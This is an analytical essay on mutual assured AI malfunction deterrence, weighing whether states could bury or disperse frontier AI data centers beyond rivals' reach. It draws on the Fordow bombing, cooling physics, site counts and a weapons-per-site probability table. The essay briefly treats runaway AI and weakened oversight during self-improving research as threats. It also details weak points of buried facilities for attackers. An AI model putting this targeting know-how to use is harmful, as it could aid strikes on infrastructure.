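# Hardening and dispersal as a challenge to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deterrence

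## What is MAIM, and why does it need AI projects to stay exposed?

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. A state that bids for dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds, by hacking, through insiders or, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy, along with nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands) and competitiveness (not letting other states get ahead).

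Training a leading model takes the processing capacity, or compute, of many thousands of specialized chips. Companies keep these chips in very large data centers that a foreign government can find and, in principle, damage. If a state could protect its compute well enough, MAIM's threat of sabotage would no longer deter it.

### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that when one state is close to building it, rivals have reason to stop the project early, because it threatens them whether or not the state can control the system. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons and cyber capabilities that nobody else can match, perhaps even a way around other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system endangers every country,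 including the builder.

Promises of good behavior would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia. A state with overwhelming power would no longer face the outside pressure that normally makes governments keep their word.

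All this assumes that one state pulls far ahead, which critics doubt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States led China by only about six months between 2022 and 2025, and that China could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become a gap that the other state never closes if it allowed the leader to start an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their own successors at machine speed. Human oversight would also be weakest during a recursion. For both reasons, a recursion is the activity they most want to deter and their clearest example of a red line, a threshold whose crossing would justify sabotage.

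The length of a recursion matters because rivals need time to notice it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a project of the research organization RAND, instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives anyone hegemony. If this is right, the motive for a preventive attack is much weaker than MAIM's proponents assume, although Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might still strike.

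### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project. They order the options on an escalation ladder, from quiet measures up to open war.

Espionage is the lowest rung on MAIM's escalation ladder. Intelligence agencies hack into a rival's AI companies, or recruit people inside them, to learn what they are building and how close it is to completion. This does no damage itself, but states depend on the intelligence to decide whether to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that agencies need no new doctrine for this step, because watching a rival's technology is already their job.

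The next step is covert sabotage. An insider, perhaps under blackmail, could tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers could also secretly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected, and they may not know why. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program.

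If covert attacks achieve too little, a state can move to overt cyberattacks. The paper's examples are attacks on nearby power plants and on the systems that cool a data center's chips. A data center can't run without electricity or cooling, even if its software is intact.

Kinetic strikes are higher on the escalation ladder. These are physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, using weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they include them because a government might judge a rival's dominance, or a runaway AI, to be worse than the consequences of an attack.

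The last rung in the text is broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI or moves up existing military escalation ladders toward general war. The paper's diagram of the ladder has a large-scale attack on many data centers at the top, so the ladder does include a case in which hitting one or two sites would not be enough.

Oscar Delaney draws the ladder differently in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. His version includes the frequent assassination of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the milder ones below it.

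Escalating gradually is meant to give the other side chances to back down, and to show resolve without starting at the most dangerous step. It also has a more practical purpose, since the attacker may not know whether mild methods work until it has tried them. David Abecassis gives this reason in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

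Each rung also depends on a different kind of exposure. A spy needs one good source, and a saboteur needs access to a network or an employee. A missile campaign needs the location of every important site, weapons that can reach and destroy each one, and few enough sites that the attacker doesn't run out of weapons. A state could therefore block the upper rungs by moving its chips while leaving its staff and networks as exposed as before, or it could secure its staff and networks while leaving its chips exposed.

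### Denial, punishment and credibility

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it less worthwhile, and strategists distinguish two ways of doing so. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Abecassis's example is a country that arms an ally so that the ally could probably beat back an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds, as when governments threaten economic sanctions against a would-be invader.

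Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder rely on denial. Sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centers all aim to make the AI project fail. The threat becomes punishment only near the top, where the attacker targets assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis draws on the wider deterrence literature to argue that credible denial is usually more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial must actually work. A country that expects sanctions can weigh a known penalty against the gain, whereas one that expects sabotage has to judge how likely the sabotage is to succeed. If the gain is lasting dominance over every rival, a fair chance of success may be enough for the country to go ahead. Abecassis suspects that maiming attacks would only delay a determined state, and that MAIM would then have to fall back on punishment, which is more dangerous. Abecassis also acknowledges that leaders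 are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a vast investment could stop them even where a cold calculation favored going ahead.

A threat is credible only if the target believes that the threatener is able to carry it out and willing to do so despite the consequences for itself. For example, a hint that the United States might intervene against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan restrains Beijing only if Chinese leaders think that American forces could make a difference and that Washington would accept the losses. Protecting AI projects weakens both an attacker's ability and its willingness to carry out a threat against them. It lowers the attacker's chance of success and, by forcing the attacker to consider heavier weapons or more targets, increases what the attacker stands to lose by trying.

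Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a further objection, that even a credible threat of denial may give a state little reason to stop its AI program. They argued that the state loses the program whether it gives it up or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM must stop every such state. A threat aimed at intelligence recursion in particular could still push a rival toward less risky methods, and a rival that insisted on protecting itself would have to spend money and time that could have gone to research. This reply is reasonable, but it defends a less ambitious goal, slowing a rival rather than deterring it.

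### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. MAD depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. That retaliation would come only after the other side had struck.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to disrupt a rival's AI project once it sees the project as an imminent danger, before anyone uses the AI as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They conclude that some familiar objections to MAIM are mistaken. The attacker's own AI does not need to survive a first strike, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Nor does the victim need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of sabotage can deter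 even if the saboteur stays anonymous. They also argue that MAIM need only hold for some years, until states can move to a regime with better verification, whereas MAD has had to help prevent nuclear war for generations.

Under MAD, a state strengthens the balance by hiding its missiles in submarines or putting them in reinforced silos, because its retaliation becomes more certain and a surprise attack on it less useful. Hiding or reinforcing data centers weakens the balance under MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to destroy them. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff and recommends protecting AI projects for that reason. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, find it generally unhelpful to judge MAIM by MAD's assumptions.

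### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims that readers have often conflated. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default because leading AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and powerful states have reason to sabotage them. On this view, a state that races for dominance should expect sabotage with or without a treaty. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition and make it more stable, for example by agreeing on red lines, opening data centers to inspection and not fortifying them.

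Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath their essay, accepted that the paper could have been clearer and stated the normative claim more sharply, saying that states should work to keep AI projects mutually vulnerable even as circumstances change. This implies that the vulnerability might not last by itself.

Delaney later broke the descriptive claim into three premises and estimated the odds of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about 70% to the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives about 60% to the premise that it will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, Delaney again gives about 60% to the premise that the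 United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three premises hold is then roughly 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), though these are one analyst's rough judgments. Protection matters to the last premise, which Delaney doubts partly because American development might simply continue in underground or scattered data centers.

A person can accept one claim and reject the other. Someone might expect states to threaten each other's data centers but wish they would not, or might want such a regime but doubt that it will form.

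### Why exposure matters

A state that wanted to escape the threat could protect its compute in several ways. Hardening means making a facility better able to survive attack, for example by building a data center inside a mountain, surrounding it with air defenses, or strengthening its computer security. Dispersal means spreading chips over many sites so that losing any one matters less. A company with fifty modest data centers, for example, can keep working after losing one. Dispersal alone does not guarantee that the scattered chips can do the work of a single large cluster. Decentralized training goes further by training one model on chips at several distant sites, such as three cities, that exchange updates over a network.

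Hendrycks and Khoja argue that none of this is a serious obstacle yet. Frontier data centers, they say, are too large and give off too much heat for states to put them underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time that a competitor in a race can hardly spare.

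Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyze a scenario much like MAIM and find it stable only while states can see into each other's AI projects and can sabotage them. They judged both conditions likely to hold in 2025, when frontier training took many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Such a regime also needs security that is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a foreign intelligence service in.

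MAIM requires states to be able to see rival AI projects as well as strike them. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the United States and China are both prone to misread each other's progress, and could miss a real advance or attack over ordinary work that they mistook for a threat. Concealing a project makes both errors more likely.

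MAIM can work only if rivals can find the AI projects they fear and disable them in time. Critics argue that a state set on superintelligence would bury its data centers, scatter its chips or train its models across many sites. Its rivals would then have either a threat too weak to be believed or a plan requiring so many strikes that carrying it out would mean a major war.

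## Can a frontier data center be buried out of reach?

MAIM's proponents think burial is impractical, at least on the timescale of an AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state might try it, because no current defense can protect a surface data center from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, adding several years, and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer under rock would be much harder than cooling the small installations existing underground. Refitting the cavern later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

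The paper gives no source for its time and cost figures, and nobody has built an underground data center on this scale. The best available checks are the prices that bunker builders quote, the physics of cooling, and the smaller underground sites that already exist. The closest test of whether depth protects a site from bombs is the American attack on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in June 2025.

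### The price of digging

In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) cites Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a bunker real estate firm in Kansas. Hall said a new nuclear-hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a surface building. At that rate, a shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million, excluding energy, cooling and servers.

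This is little money compared with the cost of an AI campus. The first gigawatt of the campus that the United Arab Emirates is building with American companies costs $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If a gigawatt of chips and supporting equipment needs 3 million square feet of floor, roughly in line with large American campuses, the shell would cost $6 billion underground at Hall's price and $3 billion on the surface. Burial would then add about a tenth to the $30 billion. Hall's price may well not hold for caverns this large, but even at five times that price, the shell would cost $30 billion and the whole project would cost a little less than twice as much as on the surface.

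Denis Patrikeev, a consultant at the Russian firm iKS-Consulting, expects an underground data center to cost 30 to 40% more to build than a surface one of the same capacity and reliability, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026). The extra money pays for mining work, waterproofing and ventilation.

Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of several hundred billion dollars covers the whole project, including the chips. At the Emirati price, a ten-gigawatt campus would cost $300 billion above ground, so most of their total probably reflects the size of the project and not the digging. A government that expected lasting dominance from superintelligence might well pay the extra cost of burying the campus, but it would then have less money for chips, which would hurt it in a close race.

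### Time, and room to grow

The argument about construction time is stronger, although the paper's multiple looks high here too. Hall estimates that an underground facility takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for a surface data center. That is about double the fastest surface builds and only slightly longer than the slowest. His estimate may not be reliable for a frontier data center, because he sells bunkers and most of Survival Condo's clients want something smaller than a city block.

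A gigawatt site would require far more excavation. Three million square feet is about 280,000 square meters. With ceilings 8 meters high, crews would have to remove about 2.2 million cubic meters of solid rock, which would break up into more than 3 million cubic meters of rubble. They could dig many halls at once, so the time would not grow in proportion to the volume, and a disused mine would save part of the work, but three years still looks optimistic.

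The delay matters less if the state keeps training models in surface data centers while it digs, then moves its newest chips underground when the halls are ready. Burial would then take some money and engineers but wouldn't set the state's research back by years. However, its AI program would remain exposed until the digging was finished, and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, rivals could attack the site during construction.

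Data centers are harder to expand underground. A company can add capacity on the surface by putting up another building next door, but underground it has to excavate new halls near ones full of running equipment and bring more power and cooling through the same mountain. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the owner could raise the site's computing power without digging by replacing the hardware, but only until the power supply or cooling reaches its limit. ServerNews gives the working life of an underground data center as 15 to 20 years, and AI companies replace their chips far more often. The designers would therefore have to guess how much power and cooling several future generations of hardware will need.

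### Getting the heat out

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A 1-gigawatt site has to remove about a billion joules of heat every second, whether it is above ground or buried.

The usual way to move so much heat is with water. Warming one kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so a kilogram that warms by 10°C carries away 41,860 joules. The necessary flow is:

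1,000,000,000 ÷ 41,860 ≈ 23,900 kilograms per second

That is about 24 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. If the operators let the water warm by 20°C instead, they would need half as much.

Evaporation needs much less water, because each kilogram that evaporates takes about 2.4 million joules with it. A gigawatt of heat would evaporate about 417 kilograms a second, or 36,000 cubic meters a day, which the operators would have to replace. At 150 liters per person, the same amount would meet the daily household needs of 240,000 people.

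Neither figure rules out burial. A tunnel only about 3.2 meters across could carry the full 24 cubic meters of water per second at a speed of 3 meters a second, and a second tunnel would carry the return flow. Hydroelectric stations inside mountains pass far larger flows. The Lefdal data center in Norway, in a disused mine beside a fjord, already uses cold seawater for cooling on a smaller scale.

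Air would be a much worse coolant. If it warmed by 15°C, the site would need about 55,000 cubic meters of it every second. At 10 meters a second, that flow would need shafts with a total cross-section of 5,500 square meters, equal to a square hole 74 meters on each side. The surrounding rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it for long.

Engineers could probably cool a buried one-gigawatt data center with water from a nearby river, lake or sea. But the heat would still have to come out at the surface, through cooling towers, banks of fans or a stream of warm water, and satellites with infrared sensors can look for all of these.

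Nuclear facilities are easier to hide than frontier data centers, and states have managed to hide them. Iran declared an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2025. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Centrifuges use little electricity, so an enrichment plant gives off little heat. Hendrycks and Khoja object that frontier data centers are too large and too hot to go underground easily. This is a stronger argument against hiding a data center than against shielding its chips from bombs.

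### What stays at the surface

A buried data center still depends on equipment outside. Its electricity normally arrives by high-voltage line at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The owner could put the transformers in the cavern and run the last few kilometers of cable underground. But the cable still has to join the public grid somewhere, and an attacker could cut the supply there or at the power stations that feed the grid.

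The cooling plant is probably the hardest part to protect. Cooling towers and fans need open air, cover a large area and break easily. Cooling with water from a lake or the sea is easier to defend because the intakes and outlets can lie below the surface, but an attacker may still find and block them.

Fiber-optic cables matter less for training. The chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the building, so a site that already had its training data could keep training a model for some time without an outside connection. It could not serve customers until the connection was restored.

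A buried data center would depend on its entrances, since staff and spare parts have to pass through them. Chips and other components fail regularly in a large cluster, so blocking the entrances would gradually reduce the site's computing capacity even if the underground halls stayed intact.

On-site power would remove the dependence on the grid but make cooling harder. A diesel generator yields roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of fuel, so supplying 1 gigawatt for a day, or 24 million kilowatt-hours, would take about 6 million liters, around 200 large tanker truckloads. The generators would also need air intakes and exhausts, and they give off more energy as waste heat than they deliver as electricity. A nuclear reactor could run for more than a year without refueling, but a typical one turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. If the reactor were also underground,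 the complex would have to shed about 3 gigawatts of heat instead of one.

If an attack disabled the cooling plant, the site could temporarily store its heat in water. One gigawatt over a day comes to 86.4 trillion joules. Absorbing that by warming water from 20°C to 60°C would take about 516,000 cubic meters, equal to a cube 80 meters on each side, and each additional day would require the same amount again. Such reserves could cover a short interruption or an orderly shutdown, but not months of operation without the cooling plant.

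An attacker could therefore stop a buried data center without reaching the chips. This supports MAIM's proponents, but burial would still protect them from destruction, and chips are the most expensive part and the slowest to replace in bulk. Training software also regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, so a sudden blackout might set the developers back only a few hours, plus the time needed for repairs. Replacement transformers can take a year or more to arrive, unless the owner has stored spares underground. Pumps and pipes are quicker to replace. Delaney's estimate of China's chances used a delay of at least six months as its measure. To keep a well-stocked site shut down that long, an attacker would probably have to bomb it again as it was repaired.

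### Underground data centers, existing and planned

Data center operators in the United States, China and Europe already use old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, as Reuters notes. ServerNews lists several examples, mostly in former military or civil defense sites.

| Site | Setting | Use or status |
|---|---|---|
| Rucloud, Korolyov, near Moscow | Soviet military bunker, retired in the early 1990s | Commercial cloud services |
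| Oracle, Israel | 50 meters underground | Cloud services; Oracle announced its plans in 2021 |
| Bahnhof, Gothenburg, Sweden | Second World War bomb shelter | Planned; announced in 2025 |
| Scandinavian Data Centers, Sweden | Underground military factory | Planned, with energy storage |
| Traben-Trarbach, Germany | Former NATO bunker | Criminals used it to host illegal activity |

None of them is a site for training frontier models. Most of the owners wanted a secure place for data and online services, which is a much smaller job than training. The cheapest facility Survival Condo has priced is an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million. At the same ratio of floor area to power as before, it could hold about 18 megawatts of equipment. The Emirati campus is due to reach 5 gigawatts, almost 280 times as much. Even its first stage, 200 megawatts due to start up in 2026, would need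 about eleven such bunkers.

That campus is also the closest thing to a plan for a buried frontier-scale AI facility. Emirati officials began reviewing the project after Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the government was revising its original plan for a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Most of them expected a network of data centers across the country, with some underground. Officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The likely places are the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and northeast, since the country is mostly flat desert.

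The plan is still vague. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Builders expect to finish the first gigawatt above ground, largely as designed, with some added protection against air attack. Across the project, officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling, as well as burial, which seems to be meant for a minority of the chips.

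Russia has moved in the same direction since Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the internet company Yandex in October 2026, an attack described in Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Later that month the Digital Development Ministry recommended putting strategically important data centers underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) later reported that Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, was planning underground data centers of its own. It was in talks about a joint project with Nornickel, a mining giant with the excavation skills and cold locations that such a project needs.

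According to ServerNews, Rostelecom's scheme has three layers: backup copies of data, services spread over distant sites, and finally burial. The likely customers are government bodies and large companies that can't tolerate an interruption. These data centers have to withstand drones, which carry small warheads. A roof that stops a drone may do nothing against a bomb designed to break bunkers, so the Russian plans provide little evidence about whether a state could protect a frontier AI project from a major power.

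### What happened at Fordow

Iran built the Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and analysts commonly estimate that its halls are 80 to 90 meters underground. American B-2 bombers attacked it on June 22, 2025, nine days into an Israeli air campaign against Iran. They used the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed for buried targets. It can penetrate more than 200 feet (about 60 meters) below ground, according to The Tribune's *Assessing satellite images, experts suggest Fordow, Iran's most important nuke site*. By those figures, a single bomb would not have reached the halls.

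The United States dropped twelve bombs on Iran's buried centrifuge facility. Satellite images showed only six craters, and analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that two bombs had gone into each. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* compared the craters with older images of the construction work and found that the bombers had apparently aimed at ventilation shafts. Iran had put its centrifuges too deep for one bomb to reach, but the facility still needed ventilation. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS explains in Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites* that a shaft offers a more direct route to the core of a deep facility.

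Officials and analysts disagreed from the start about how much damage the bombs did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Pentagon press conference on the day of the attack that Iran's nuclear ambitions "have been obliterated", according to Michigan Public (2025). At the same briefing, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported severe damage but said it was too soon to say whether Iran retained some nuclear capability. Outside analysts Jeffrey Lewis and David Albright thought the strikes might well have worked but said it was difficult to be sure.

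Estimates of the delay differed just as widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency put it at months in an early assessment that was leaked, and the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Albright and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the wider campaign had set the nuclear program back significantly.

Later images support the higher estimates. By mid-July 2025, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update*, Iran had built access roads at Fordow and covered the craters with soil, probably while it assessed the damage. Five months after the war, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found little activity at Fordow and no sign that Iran could enrich uranium in significant quantities, according to a summary in The Yeshiva World's *Five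 Months After the 12-Day War*. Nobody has confirmed this from inside, and in November 2026 Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran has meanwhile continued to dig elsewhere. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* covers Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran worked there in 2026 to raise and harden the tunnel entrances, pave roads and clear away excavated rock. The analysts could see this work in satellite images, but they could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside.

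Fordow is an imperfect guide to an attack on a data center. Centrifuges spin so fast that a shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck them. Chips have no moving parts, so more of them might survive a near miss, although broken coolant pipes could ruin many. But a data center needs far more power and cooling than an enrichment plant, which gives an attacker more ways to shut it down from outside.

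An AI developer can also keep copies of a model's weights in several places, which Iran can't do with enriched uranium. Destroying the cavern would take away the chips needed to train the next model, but the developer could still run a finished model elsewhere.

The United States also had unusual advantages when it attacked Fordow. It had a bomb and a stealth bomber designed for such targets, the GBU-57 and the B-2. Israel had already spent days attacking Iran's air defenses, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China has no publicly known equivalent of the B-2 and the GBU-57 in service, and a raid on a data center inside the United States would be far more dangerous. The United States has the right bomb for a raid on a buried Chinese site, but it would face much stronger air defenses and a nuclear-armed opponent.

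## How many sites would an attacker have to find and hit?

Raiding one mountain is a much smaller task than attacking every site where a rival keeps AI chips. Mazarr thinks the number of targets alone makes MAIM's threat of physical attack unworkable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr doesn't count these targets or say what qualifies as one. A target could be a whole campus, a single building or the power station next door. The number also depends on the attacker's goal, since stopping one company's training run takes far fewer strikes than destroying all of a country's AI chips.

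### Where the chips are

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. By December 2026 the count covered 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. The five largest, all in the United States, had 4.4 gigawatts, or 28% of the total. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, had 8% of the total.

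Many data centers are missing from the count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five largest sites hold around 13% of the world total (0.28 × 0.46).

The record for power at a single AI data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the largest campus now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, list proposals several times larger, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. They warn that such campuses concentrate great economic and military value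 in a handful of fixed places. That concentration would make MAIM easier to carry out, because an attacker would have few sites to find and hit.

Chinese sites are smaller than American ones. The table compares the five largest American sites with five Chinese ones that Epoch AI lists as operating. The Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *AI data centers updates*. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed.

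| Site | Country | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | United States | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 636 | 769,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 |
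| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 | 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 | 32,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 118 | 48,000 |

The five Chinese sites together have less than a quarter of the compute at Colossus 2, but these are only the sites that outsiders have verified. When Epoch's database had 86 entries, three were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the data, notes that the small number reflects the limits of open sources. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the AI developer Z.ai has since finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on.

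Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how much the count misses. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that the city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. Its data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. That is roughly three times the maximum draw of the VNET campus there, including cooling. Some of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, and some of the 84 projects are probably still plans. Even so, an attacker who knew only about the VNET campus would not have known about most of the city's data centers.

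ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated earlier in 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.8 million were inside China. The five sites in the table hold at most a fifth of the compute inside China. China has much less compute to protect than the United States, but it seems to keep a larger share of it outside giant campuses.

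### Are there hundreds of targets?

If the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, the rest would need about 18 gigawatts of IT power at the same efficiency. At 50 to 100 megawatts per site, that would be another 180 to 370 data centers. Most of the world's AI compute is American, so an attacker who wanted to destroy nearly all the AI compute in the United States would probably face hundreds of targets, and Mazarr's number is about right for that goal.

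An individual developer depends on far fewer sites. At the end of 2025, xAI (now part of SpaceX) had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, around 550,000 of them in two Memphis data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic had at least a million, with about half a million at one Amazon campus in Indiana. Two or three successful strikes could have deprived either company of much of its compute.

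Mazarr's claim about military ability also fits the United States better than China. American submarines and bombers can reach northern China with conventional cruise missiles and carry enough of them to attack dozens of sites, though Chinese air defenses would stop some. China has fewer conventional weapons that can cross the Pacific. Most of its missiles with the range to hit the continental United States carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw even a few approaching could not safely assume they were conventional.

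An attacker could also smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it hid them in trucks and attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. Drones carry little explosive, but it could be enough to wreck a data center's transformers and cooling equipment. China could conceivably attack a few American campuses this way, but attacking several hundred would take so many people and trucks that American police would probably discover the operation. Most American and Chinese data centers are deep inside their own countries, which Vogt and Kollars expect to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

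### How the number of weapons grows

A simple example shows why dispersal makes an attack so much harder. Suppose that all sites are identical, that each weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target, and that weapons succeed or fail independently. The 70% figure is illustrative and doesn't describe any real weapon.

One weapon leaves its target standing 30% of the time. Two leave it standing 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and three leave it standing 2.7% of the time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of destroying one site therefore needs three weapons. With *n* sites and *k* weapons for each, the chance of destroying all of them is:

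(1 − 0.3^k)^n

Three weapons per site are no longer enough when there are ten sites. Each site would have a 97.3% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all ten is 0.973^10, or 76%. Four weapons per site raise that chance to 92% and five to 98%, so the attacker needs about 50 in total. A hundred sites require seven weapons each, or about 700.

| Sites | Weapons per site | Total, fired in one salvo | Total, if the attacker can check the damage and fire again |
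|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 19 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | about 160 |

The last column applies to an attacker who fires one weapon at each site, checks which sites survived and fires again only at those. This saves most of the weapons, because the attacker doesn't fire at sites it has already destroyed. But it takes longer, and the defender can use the pauses to move chips, bring in air defenses or retaliate.

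The attacker can also use fewer weapons by accepting that some sites may survive. A hundred weapons, one for each of a hundred sites, would destroy about 70 sites on average, and 200 would destroy about 91. The other 500 weapons in the full salvo are for making sure that the roughly nine remaining sites are destroyed.

Splitting up a single campus has the same effect. If a company divided a one-gigawatt site into twenty sites of 50 megawatts each, the attacker would need about 100 weapons in one salvo, up from three. But the company would have to pay for twenty power connections and twenty sets of staff.

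Counting sites is complicated because one campus can contain several targets. The VNET campus in Ulanqab has four operating buildings and at least seven more planned or under construction. An attacker who wants to wreck the chips has to target each building, but one who only wants to stop the work might hit a substation that serves them all. Assuming that strikes on different sites succeed or fail independently also favors the attacker, because air defenses that work better than expected would cut the success rate at every site at once, and extra weapons would then help less.

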